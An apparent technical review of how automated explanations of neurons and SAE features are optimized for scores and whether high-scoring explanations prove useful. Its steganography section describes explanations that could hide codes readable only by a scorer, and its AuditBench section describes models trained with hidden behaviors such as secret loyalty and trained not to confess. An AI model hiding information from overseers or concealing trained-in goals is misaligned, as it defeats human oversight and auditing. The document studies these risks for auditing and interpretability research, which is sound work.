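In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used selection to explain all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and a scorer ranked them by simulation score on 20 top passages and five random ones that the explainer hadn't seen. The team then trained GPT-4o mini to write the winning explanations directly (distillation). For the final database, the trained explainer wrote 25 explanations per neuron, and the team again kept the best. The untrained explainer would have needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's score with 50.

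The team also trained the scorer, a small Llama model, to predict activations, first from randomly chosen explanations and then from the ones its earlier version ranked highest. This made scoring cheap enough to cover every neuron, at about $0.046 each including the explanations, but it also trained the scorer heavily on one explainer's style.

Choi and colleagues rescored the winning explanations for 100 neurons on new passages to check whether they had won by luck. The average score was only 0.04 lower. If the 25 scores for a neuron typically had a standard deviation of 0.10, this drop would imply an $R$ of about 0.8. Most of the gain was therefore repeatable, at least with the same scorer.

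Choi and colleagues also compared the automated explanations with a human expert's on those fresh passages. The automated explanations averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automated one scored higher for 75 of 100 neurons. To check that the trained scorer wasn't just favoring its usual style, they repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated explanation still scored higher for 65 neurons, although the evidence for the automated explanations' lead was weaker (p = 0.02).

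The expert's explanations were also optimized for the score, because the expert could see the trained scorer's results and revise. The team chose the expert, one of the authors, from four people for writing the highest-scoring explanations. The expert tried an average of three explanations per neuron, against 25 for the machine. If both wrote equally good explanations on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and an $R$ of 0.8, choosing from 25 attempts instead of three would give the machine a lead of about 0.09 on fresh passages. The observed lead of 0.06 therefore shows that the machine's whole procedure scores well, but not that it writes better explanations on average.

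Nobody rated the explanations in this comparison for accuracy or clarity. A different measure gives some support for selecting explanations by simulation score. In the generative test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, explanations selected this way for neurons in the same model passed 4.2 percentage points more often.

### Revising an explanation

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to its own explanations, then revise the explanations using the neuron's activations. Scores rose, but OpenAI's summary of the work gives neither the size of the gain nor a check with another measure.

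Revising an explanation can raise its score in two ways. A counterexample may provide new evidence, for instance that the neuron explained as "days of the week" also activates on "Google" after the word "on". Adding this makes the explanation more accurate, so the score should rise. Someone who sees only the score can also try different wordings until one scores well. This is again selecting the best of several candidates, though they are written one after another, so some of the gain will be luck.

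The evidence used to revise an explanation determines which errors the revision can correct. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) refines explanations repeatedly in a branching search and tests them on hard negatives (close matches that don't activate the feature). It reports that the refined explanations are better and that the stricter test reveals biases in existing methods. Such a test is a safer target for optimization than one with random negatives, because a broad explanation is less likely to score highest.

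### Training on activations

*SAEExplainer* trains an explainer with a generative test instead of a simulation score. The explainer is a language model that receives the feature's direction in place of a word in its prompt. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's default explanations. It then writes six candidate explanations for each of several thousand other features, and a second language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate. The candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four texts.

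The highest-scoring candidate becomes the winner $w$. The loser $l$ is usually the best of the candidates that scored at least 15% lower, so that the explainer learns from close comparisons. The training method, direct preference optimization, minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the explainer assigns to an explanation, $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before this round of training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the explainer close to its starting point. After one round, the improved explainer writes new candidates for a second round.

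Because the reward uses the highest activation, an explanation that is often wrong can easily score well. If each text has a 25% chance of activating the feature, at least one of four will do so 68% of the time. Like other generative tests, this reward also does not penalize an explanation for what it leaves out, so "dog" would score higher than "pet" for the pets neuron if dogs activated it slightly more strongly than cats.

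The researchers tested the explainer on 300 unfamiliar features from each of six layers in three models. The table gives averages over the six layers. Generative accuracy is the share of ten new texts that activate the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum. The input test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, compares five sentences against five others. In the output test, the researchers amplify a feature while the model writes, and a judge uses the explanation to pick the resulting text out of three sets. Guessing would score 33%.

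| Source of explanations | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 71% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| Trained explainer | 49% | 74% | 67% |

The explainer first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's default explanations, then outscored them by 21 percentage points on generative accuracy, 16 on the input test and 8 on the output test. The gain was largest on generative accuracy, the measure closest to the reward, though the three scales aren't directly comparable. Generative accuracy is only partly independent of the training, because it repeats the same kind of test with a differently worded prompt. The output test relies on different evidence, so its 8-point gain is a good sign that the explanations really improved.

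The lead over newer explanations is less certain. On one Llama layer, the explainer beat GPT-5 by 5.9 points on generative accuracy (95% interval 2.2 to 9.7), 4.7 on the input test (0.3 to 9.0) and 6.0 on the output test (0.0 to 12.0). The 5.9-point lead is calculated from a GPT-5 score of 52.5%, but the paper's main results list 54.47% for the same layer, which would cut the lead to 3.9 points.

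The strongest check is the human test described earlier. People averaged 43.67 correct choices out of 50 with the trained explainer's text, 40.67 with Claude's explanations and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default ones. With only 50 features, the lead over Claude could be chance, but the lead over Neuronpedia is probably too large for that. The activating passages were real text, so an explanation that covered only one of a feature's strong triggers would sometimes have misled people. The test did not include weak activations.

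*SAEExplainer* also contains a sign of over-optimization. When the researchers increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose each time while the output score fell. They suggest that choosing explanations for the strongest activation narrows their meaning, and they call this a fundamental trade-off. The evidence is thin because it comes from three settings on one layer. With 300 features, an output score of about 70% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a small decline could be noise.

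An explainer can also learn without a score. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes models trained on the output of existing interpretability techniques. This training doesn't push an explainer toward a scorer's biases, but the explainer learns any errors in its examples.

### Changing the unit

Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain than single neurons. The search starts with a random direction, which gives each neuron in a layer a weight. GPT-4 explains the direction and predicts its activations from the explanation. The researchers then keep those predictions fixed and adjust the weights to increase the correlation:

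$$r(v)=\text{corr}(v\cdot h_i,\;s_i)$$

Here $v$ is the direction, $h_i$ is the list of neuron activations on token $i$, and $s_i$ is the predicted activation. GPT-4 explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while single neurons in that layer averaged 0.147.

Each adjustment in this search changes the unit to fit the explanation, unlike selection and revision, which change the explanation. With the predictions fixed, finding the best direction is a linear regression. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so the search can adjust 6,400 weights. That would be enough to match almost any set of predictions on the 640 tokens of a ten-excerpt test, so a high score is informative only on text that the search didn't use.

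Even on new text, a score of 0.718 may show only that a weighted sum of neurons can track the concept, not that the model uses the direction. Such tracking is often possible. Huang and colleagues trained fairly accurate concept detectors from 16 random neurons. The average of 0.147 is a weak baseline because nobody had optimized those neurons. Running the same search on a network with random weights would be more informative. Atkinson and Feucht mention no check of the directions with a different scorer, a different measure or human raters.

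OpenAI also raised scores by training models with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's input into its activation. This changes the whole network, so a higher score may mean its neurons really are simpler. Researchers do something similar when they choose between SAE designs by average explanation score.

### What a score can reward besides accuracy

The strongest evidence is that optimizing for the score can favor explanations that are too broad. Tests by Oikarinen and colleagues showed that some scoring formulas hardly penalize an explanation that covers too much, so choosing by those formulas will sometimes favor the broader explanation. Neuronpedia users noticed this when they competed to write high-scoring explanations. One commented that the top explanation was "accurate by overgeneralizing", and another that GPT's incorrect answer scored more points than a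 better one. Nobody seems to have checked these anecdotes. A reward based on the strongest activation instead favors explanations that are too narrow.

Generative tests can also reward lists of trigger words. The input test prompts a language model to write sentences that include the explanation's words, so if the explanation quotes the right tokens, they end up in the test sentences. For one feature, the trained explainer produced an explanation about film titles containing the word "Hates". A generated sentence with three such titles reached an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded. *SAEExplainer* presents this as a success, and the explanation probably did identify the trigger. But a sentence that repeats one word three times is poor evidence of how the feature behaves in ordinary text.

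A list of tokens can still be the right explanation, so a rule against lists could remove the best one. One of the neurons that Choi and colleagues studied responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". An explanation that listed these fragments scored 0.86, while one about stability and reliability scored 0.08.

The idea that scorers reward length itself is conjecture. In the two examples that *SAEExplainer* follows through training, the explanations grew from 7 to 14 to 17 words and from 5 to 10 to 14. They also became more specific, so the higher scores may have had nothing to do with length. Testing this would require rescoring the explanations after adding words that carry no information.

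Wording that suits the scorer's prompt or training can also raise an explanation's score. Choi and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they compared two ways of showing activations to the explainer, because their scorer had been trained on explanations written with one of them. That format also scored higher with the untrained scorer, so the scorer's training can't fully explain its lead.

### Text that only a scorer can use

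A more serious worry is that an explanation could carry hidden information that a scorer can use but a person can't, which researchers call steganography. For example, an explainer might write "references to" when a unit responds to the start of a phrase and "mentions of" when it responds to the end. A scorer trained on enough of these explanations could learn the convention and predict the right tokens, while a human reader would think the two phrases meant the same thing.

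In a related method, optimizing explanations for a score sometimes made them less useful to people. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a model's activations on a single token and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The score was the share of variance that the second model recovered. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the second model recovered more of the variance from them.

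The team prevented garbled text by first training both models on readable summaries and penalizing descriptions that strayed too far from the original style. The descriptions stayed readable while the score rose from roughly 0.3 or 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8. But among the claims the team could check, the share that were false stayed about the same throughout, so a rising score didn't mean fewer errors even when the text was readable. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific Korean chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think much more training would probably bring the garbled text back.

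This method explains the activations on one token rather than a unit's behavior across many texts. Its two models also trained together, which gave them ample opportunity to develop a shared code. Choi and colleagues trained their scorer on text from a similar explainer, which created some of the same risk, and they warn that the scorer may have learned patterns people can't interpret. The risk is lower when the scorer never trains with the explainer, though the explainer could still learn to exploit patterns in how it scores. It is still a conjecture that explanations of single units contain hidden codes.

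OpenAI's evidence that people preferred its higher-scoring explanations helps rule out the obvious version of the problem, in which nonsense scores highly. It wouldn't rule out the imaginary convention above, because a person could like an explanation containing "references to" without knowing what the phrase signals. It is also weak evidence about explanations from a later explainer trained much harder on the score.

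Having people predict activations from the optimized explanations is more informative. If a scorer does well and people do badly on the same passages, the text may contain information that people can't use. Paraphrasing the explanations is an easier test, since rewording should break a code that depends on exact wording. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded ordinary explanations, most scores hardly changed, but those explanations had not been heavily optimized for a score.

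### How well the safeguards work

A held-out scorer is most useful when it comes from a different model family and has never seen the explainer's output. In Choi and colleagues' check, Llama 3.1 70B had never seen the explainer's output, but their trained scorer was also a Llama model. Two scorers can share a bias, and if they use the same passages and formula, both will miss an explanation that is too broad.

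A different measure helps most if it penalizes the error that the training rewards. This means testing recall on natural text if the explainer was trained on generated text, and using near misses or generated text if it was trained on detection scores. The automated tests in *SAEExplainer* measure little of what an explanation leaves out. One extra test checks for vagueness by taking pairs of features with very different directions and counting how often their explanations are among the most similar. This happened for 3.7% of such pairs with the trained explainer and 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default explanations; unrelated explanations would give 10%. However, the trained explainer takes the directions themselves as input, which may give it an advantage on this test.

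Length limits make explanations easier to read and leave less room for hidden information or piles of trigger words. They can't stop a short code or a short misleading phrase, and they penalize accurate explanations of units with several meanings. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a more selective filter. A language model rates each explanation against marked examples and is told to be cautious about vague words such as "things" and broad comma-separated lists. It may accept a list whose items all describe one property, so the explanation about "ab" and "stab" would pass. But the filter depends on another language model's judgment, and an explainer could also learn to produce explanations that this model rates highly.

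Human spot checks can find errors that nobody anticipated, but small samples often miss rare ones. A random sample of 50 explanations has a 92% chance of including a fault that affects one explanation in 20, but only a 39% chance if the fault affects one in 100. Researchers should therefore add extra checks of the highest-scoring explanations, where optimization is most likely to have selected for the scorer's mistakes. Reviewers also need to see real activations, because a well-optimized explanation will usually sound right even when it is wrong.

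## Do high-scoring explanations prove useful?

An explanation can pass all these checks and still not help anyone do a task. Direct evidence is scarce because most studies of usefulness test features or whole SAEs, not explanations. Hardly any compare people or agents given good explanations with those given bad ones or none. In the largest comparison so far, SAEs with higher explanation scores were somewhat better for steering a model. In a 2026 benchmark of audits for hidden behavior, SAE features gave an AI auditor little help.

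### What counts as use

Different tasks need different things from an explanation, and each can fail for reasons unrelated to it.

| Task | What the explanation must get right | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model by amplifying a feature | what the feature does to the output | the feature has little effect, or the text turns to nonsense |
| Finding features for a classifier | which inputs activate the feature | no feature matches the category |
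| Removing an unwanted association | whether the feature belongs to the association | other features carry the same association |
| Searching explanations during an audit | enough to make the auditor look closer | the feature is inactive on the auditor's prompts |

A feature can also be useful when its explanation is wrong. If a feature explained as "recipes" responds to spam instead, an engineer who trains a spam filter on all the features will find that feature without reading its explanation. An SAE can have a high average explanation score even if the one feature someone needs is badly explained.

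### Replacing a neuron with its predicted activations

OpenAI's ablation score, which swaps a neuron's real activations for the scorer's predictions, was an early attempt to weigh a scorer's mistakes by their consequences. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

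Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the scorer's predictions for neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over tokens, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are the same. An explanation that does no better than the average activation scores 0.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found correlation a reasonable proxy for this score. But Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that most of OpenAI's explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text. Both can be true. Suppose that researchers rescale the predictions to fit the activations as well as possible. If the correlation is $r$ and the activations have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$, compared with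 $\sigma^2$ for the average activation. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the error. If errors matter equally on all text, then:

$$\text{ablation score}\approx 1-\frac{(1-r^2)\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}=r^2$$

A correlation of 0.8 then gives an ablation score of 0.64, but a correlation of 0.2 gives only 0.04. The two measures would rank explanations in the same order even if nearly all the ablation scores were tiny.

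Oikarinen and Weng found a clear quadratic relationship of this kind in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They measured the absolute change in the classifier's loss, which for small errors should grow in proportion to the error, not its square. By the same reasoning, the score should be about $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The last column of the table gives this predicted score, calculated from each method's average correlation.

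| Method | Average correlation | Average ablation score | Predicted from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear Explanations, using dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Linear Explanations, using SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

The prediction is very close for the two best methods but too low for the others, perhaps because a few well-explained neurons raise the average ablation score more than they raise the average correlation. So correlation tracks ablation here, but it makes the explanations look better than they are. Replacing the real activations with the best method's predictions disturbs the classifier's loss only 7% less than replacing them with a constant.

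The ablation score still doesn't test whether an explanation describes the neuron's effect on the output. The scorer only has to predict when the neuron activates, and the rest of the network turns those predicted activations into an output. An explanation could get a perfect ablation score even if an engineer couldn't use it to predict what doubling the neuron's activation would do.

### How much of the effect comes from the strongest activations

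Oikarinen and Weng also set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and measured the change in loss and accuracy on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. An explanation that covers only the top images therefore leaves out most of what the neuron does. One neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who switched it off because it was labeled "skiing" would probably also change how the network classifies dogs.

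The method probably makes the effect look more spread out than it is. Setting a neuron to zero disturbs the network even on images where the neuron has its usual activation. An SAE feature is already zero on most text, so setting it to zero affects the network only on text that activates it. The finding is a good reason for caution about neurons in image models, but the percentages don't apply to SAE features.

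### Why inputs may say little about effects

Explanation scores depend only on an SAE's encoder, but steering depends mostly on the directions in its decoder:

$$x^{\text{steer}}=x+\alpha\,m\,v$$

Here $x$ is the model's activations, $v$ is the feature's decoder direction, $m$ is a scale such as the feature's highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength the engineer chooses. The engineer adds the direction whether or not the text would have activated the feature, so an explanation that predicts activations well on ordinary text has not been tested on the effects of steering.

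Liu and colleagues measured how often a feature's effect on the output differs in meaning from the text that activates it. Among the Gemma 2 2B features for which their agent found reliable explanations of both, the two differed in 70.7% of cases. That figure includes related pairs, such as a feature that activates on "cat" and promotes "cute", so it doesn't mean that 70.7% of explanations would mislead an engineer. But someone who amplified the "cat" feature to get more text about cats might get affectionate language instead.

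Explanations can also be written from a feature's effects, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in two ways in 2025. They either amplified a feature and listed the tokens that became more likely, or passed its direction through the matrix that turns the model's last layer into predictions and listed the top tokens. These output-based descriptions captured a feature's effect on the output better than descriptions of the activating text did, but they were worse at predicting what activates the feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests. This is a strong reason to give users both descriptions. The results are also a reason not to expect detection or simulation scores to show which description is more useful for steering.

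Liu and colleagues also score output descriptions, using the tokens that a feature makes more or less likely:

$$S_{\text{out}}=\text{Coverage}-\text{Penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of the total increase that falls on tokens matching the description. Penalty is the decrease on matching tokens, divided by the total increase. Suppose that amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "Affectionate words" covers all of the increase and scores 1. "Words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it has a penalty of 1/4 and scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Unlike many input-based scores, this one penalizes overly broad descriptions.

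On 100 features, the agent's descriptions scored 66.7% on average, compared with 27.8% for the method that lists tokens after amplification. Some of this lead probably comes from optimizing for the score, since the agent could use it as feedback to revise each description up to ten times. The agent also used about 150 times as many tokens per feature, including its work on the other two explanations.

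*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al.) audited high-scoring explanations and likewise found "little to no causal efficacy" in interventions on the neurons.

### Ninety SAEs compared

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (October 2025) tests most directly whether explanation scores predict usefulness for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, with about 50 active on each token at the sparsest level and about 820 at the densest.

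For the explanation score, they used SAEBench's test with 14 passages and averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. To measure usefulness, they steered the model with each of those features, following the AxBench benchmark's procedure. They amplified the feature while the model responded to ten everyday instructions. They used five of the instructions to pick the best of six amplification strengths, then scored the responses to the other five.

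GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept in question ($C$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($I$), and whether it was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{steering score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The concept rating makes this partly a test of the explanation. If a feature reliably makes the model write about buffers but its explanation is "round shapes", the responses get 0.

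The steering scores were very low, averaging 0.133 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.171 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.142 for Gemma 2 9B on a scale that goes up to 2. A response with no 0 among its three ratings scores at least 1, so at most 13% to 17% of responses, depending on the model, can have avoided a 0. Most attempts at steering failed outright, whatever the SAE's explanation score.

### A weak but real association

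The study measured agreement between the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of SAEs, it checks whether the one with the higher explanation score also has the higher steering score:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over 4,005 pairs of SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between explanation score and steering performance was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), which the paper calls relatively weak. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. Kendall's measure gives smaller numbers than the more familiar Pearson correlation. For normally distributed scores, 0.298 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.45. An explanation score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two SAEs, though it carries some information.

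Sparsity accounts for part of the association. When the researchers compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average fell to 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Within these groups, the figure was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, 0.18 at the two middle levels and slightly negative at the two densest. Each group has only 15 SAEs, so these figures are rough. The pattern still suggests that someone who has already chosen a sparsity level will learn less from the explanation score than they would expect from the overall figure.

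These results concern averages over whole SAEs. The study doesn't show whether features with better explanations are easier to steer with than others in the same SAE, which an engineer choosing a feature would want to know. SAEs with higher average scores could be better for steering even if the best-explained features in each were no better than the rest. Unstable scores for single features would also make a relationship within an SAE hard to detect.

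### Choosing features by their effects

The researchers suspected that most features were simply unsuitable for steering, so they looked for better ones. They gave the model a neutral opening, "From my experience,", multiplied one feature's activation by ten, and measured how much the probability of the most likely next token changed:

$$\Delta C=-\log p_{\text{top}}^{\text{amplified}}+\log p_{\text{top}}^{\text{normal}}$$

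If the top token's probability goes from 0.3 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is −0.69. The features with the largest changes in either direction became candidates for steering. This measure doesn't use the explanation. The table compares it with the "output score", an earlier method by Arad and colleagues that also chooses features by their effects on the output.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
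|---|---|---|---|
| All, without selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Steering scores more than doubled with the same SAEs, so the choice of features caused much of the poor original result. As Arad and colleagues put it in their paper's title, SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features". Liu and colleagues also report that choosing steering features with their agent works better than choosing them by output score.

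The size of the new method's lead is less certain. The paper claims an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in its table work out to improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.5% may be an average of the percentage gains of individual SAEs. The researchers also tried several sets of features for each SAE, some with only one feature, and kept the set that steered best. If they reported the scores they used to pick the set, some of the gain is luck.

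The paper reports that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after selection. However, the correlation it gives, −0.069 (interval −0.20 to 0.07), is between explanation scores and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score after selection. For example, if selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.50, the second steers better both before and after, but its percentage gain is smaller (150% against 200%). If SAEs with high explanation scores tend to start with higher steering scores, dividing by the starting score also pushes the correlation with gain downward. The result shows that explanation scores don't predict how much selection will help, but they may still predict which SAE steers best afterwards.

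### Classifiers and unwanted associations

SAEBench also includes tests that are closer to practical tasks. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier works when it can use only a few features. Spurious correlation removal checks whether switching off a few features stops a classifier from relying on something irrelevant. On the same 90 SAEs, explanation scores were highest when few features were active at a time. For Gemma 2 2B, scores on the tests of removing and separating concepts improved when somewhat more features were active. An engineer who picked the SAE with the best explanation scores might therefore get one that is worse at removing an association.

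Sparse probing trains classifiers on features without using their explanations, so it tests the features themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary ones built on the model's activations, over more than a hundred datasets and under hard conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. This is good evidence against using SAE features to make classifiers more accurate. The comparison didn't test whether the explanations were true, or whether they would help someone understand what a classifier relies on.

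There is a little evidence that high-scoring explanations prove useful. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on features of the language model BERT and read the explanations of the most heavily weighted features. As Atkinson and Feucht recount, a feature explained as "professional sports teams" counted heavily toward classifying a news article as being about sport. Users would hope for this kind of match, but the example comes from looking through the results, and there is no count of how often the explanations made no sense.

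Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report the best-known success in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They found the SAE features that most affected its decisions, had a person judge what each one responded to, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The classifier then did much better on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

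This was easier than most uses of explanations because the researchers had already narrowed thousands of features down to those that affected the classifier, and the person had to decide only whether each feature was relevant to the profession. An explanation such as "feminine pronouns" would have been good enough even if the feature responded only to "she". But a person judged the features, so the study supports interpretable features in general more than it supports automated explanations or their scores.

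MAIA, the agent for explaining image neurons, had a similar success. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it studied a network trained to recognize dog breeds in pictures where the background was a misleading clue. It picked out neurons that responded to a breed whatever the background, and a classifier trained on only those neurons beat one trained on all of them. MAIA ran its own experiments on each neuron, so this result also supports careful investigation, but it doesn't show that a high score on a ready-made explanation would have been enough.

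### Explaining a search engine's mistakes

Explanations of activating text should be most useful where a feature's effect follows directly from its activation. The medical search system that Bouchacourt and Brison studied is like this. It ranks passages by cosine similarity, which for normalized activations is:

$$\text{similarity}=\sum_i q_i\,d_i$$

$q_i$ and $d_i$ are feature $i$'s activations on the query and the passage. A feature raises a passage's rank only if it is active on both, so explaining what activates it also explains its effect on the ranking.

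In one example, the query was about the lab monitoring newborns need when they take oral retinoids. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Three features explained as "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favored the acne passage, which repeats those words. Only "infant health" favored the passage with the answer. The explanations are helpful here because an engineer can see from them that the system gave too little weight to the patient's age.

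In another example, a query about how kidney stones affect quality of life activated a feature with the slightly wrong explanation "pandemic impact", and that feature helped move the right passage to the top of the results. The feature may respond to health impacts in general. A user who trusted the explanation would not see how the feature related to kidney stones.

Bouchacourt and Brison chose these examples and didn't test whether engineers diagnose more errors with the explanations than without them. They also report that explanations predicted activations best on the text collections where the search worked best, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.94. Each correlation is based on only five collections, so even for 0.94, a 95% interval goes down to about 0.34. Both measures would also fall on text unlike the training data.

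### Auditing for hidden behavior

An audit is a demanding test because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models in two ways, and also trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

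The researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time and audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool had another language model write many varied opening texts for the target to continue, and it raised success to 58.0%. The SAE tool helped little on any type of model.

That tool ran 50 general prompts through the target model and collected the 50 most active features on each token. Another language model discarded tokens whose features had no common theme, because they were probably noise. The agent still had to search a long list for clues. Suppose an SAE has 65,000 features, ten of them related to the hidden behavior, and 1% of the other features have explanations that wrongly suggest something suspicious. An auditor who searched every explanation would find about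 650 false leads and ten real ones. Explanations accurate enough to check a feature someone already suspects can still be too inaccurate for a search.

The problem may also have been with the features. The SAEs came ready-made from the company Goodfire and were presumably trained before the hidden behaviors existed, so they may have had no feature for a given behavior. Even if one existed, general prompts might not have activated it, since a model with a secret loyalty is unlikely to show it when the topic doesn't come up. The filter could also have discarded the only revealing feature on a token because the others were about something else.

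The task is harder to blame, because descriptions of a model's internal activations can help this agent with at least some behaviors. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, also read the target's activations on 50 general prompts, and they beat the agent's ordinary conversations on 8 of the 14 behaviors. However, the oracles read a different layer from the SAEs.

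Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't tell signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. A person or a stronger agent might do better with the same explanations. The study reports no scores for the explanations, so it can't show whether higher-scoring ones would have helped.

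*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* includes a different kind of safety audit, which examines why a model refuses requests and tests the answer by intervening on the model. It starts from a known behavior, so it avoids the hardest part of the search.

### Separating the explanation from the feature

Researchers could find the cause of a poor result by changing only the explanations. In an audit, one agent would get the SAE features with their real explanations, another would get the same features with shuffled explanations, and a third would get them with explanations that people had checked against the activations. If shuffling made no difference, the original explanations contributed nothing to the audit. If the checked explanations did much better, the original ones were the problem. If the checked explanations didn't help either, the problem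 would be in the features, the prompts or the agent.

A further comparison would test whether higher-scoring explanations are more useful, by giving some agents only explanations that scored above 0.9 and others only explanations that scored about 0.7. The two groups would need equally relevant features, because features that are easy to explain may also be easy to use.

Such a study is feasible. Detecting a rise in audit success from 35% to 45% takes about 370 independent audits in each group, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 with each tool. Repeated audits of the same model aren't fully independent, so more than 370 would be needed. The same design would work for steering, except that the judge should rate the text against both the real and the shuffled explanation, since a feature can change the model's output strongly without producing what its explanation describes.
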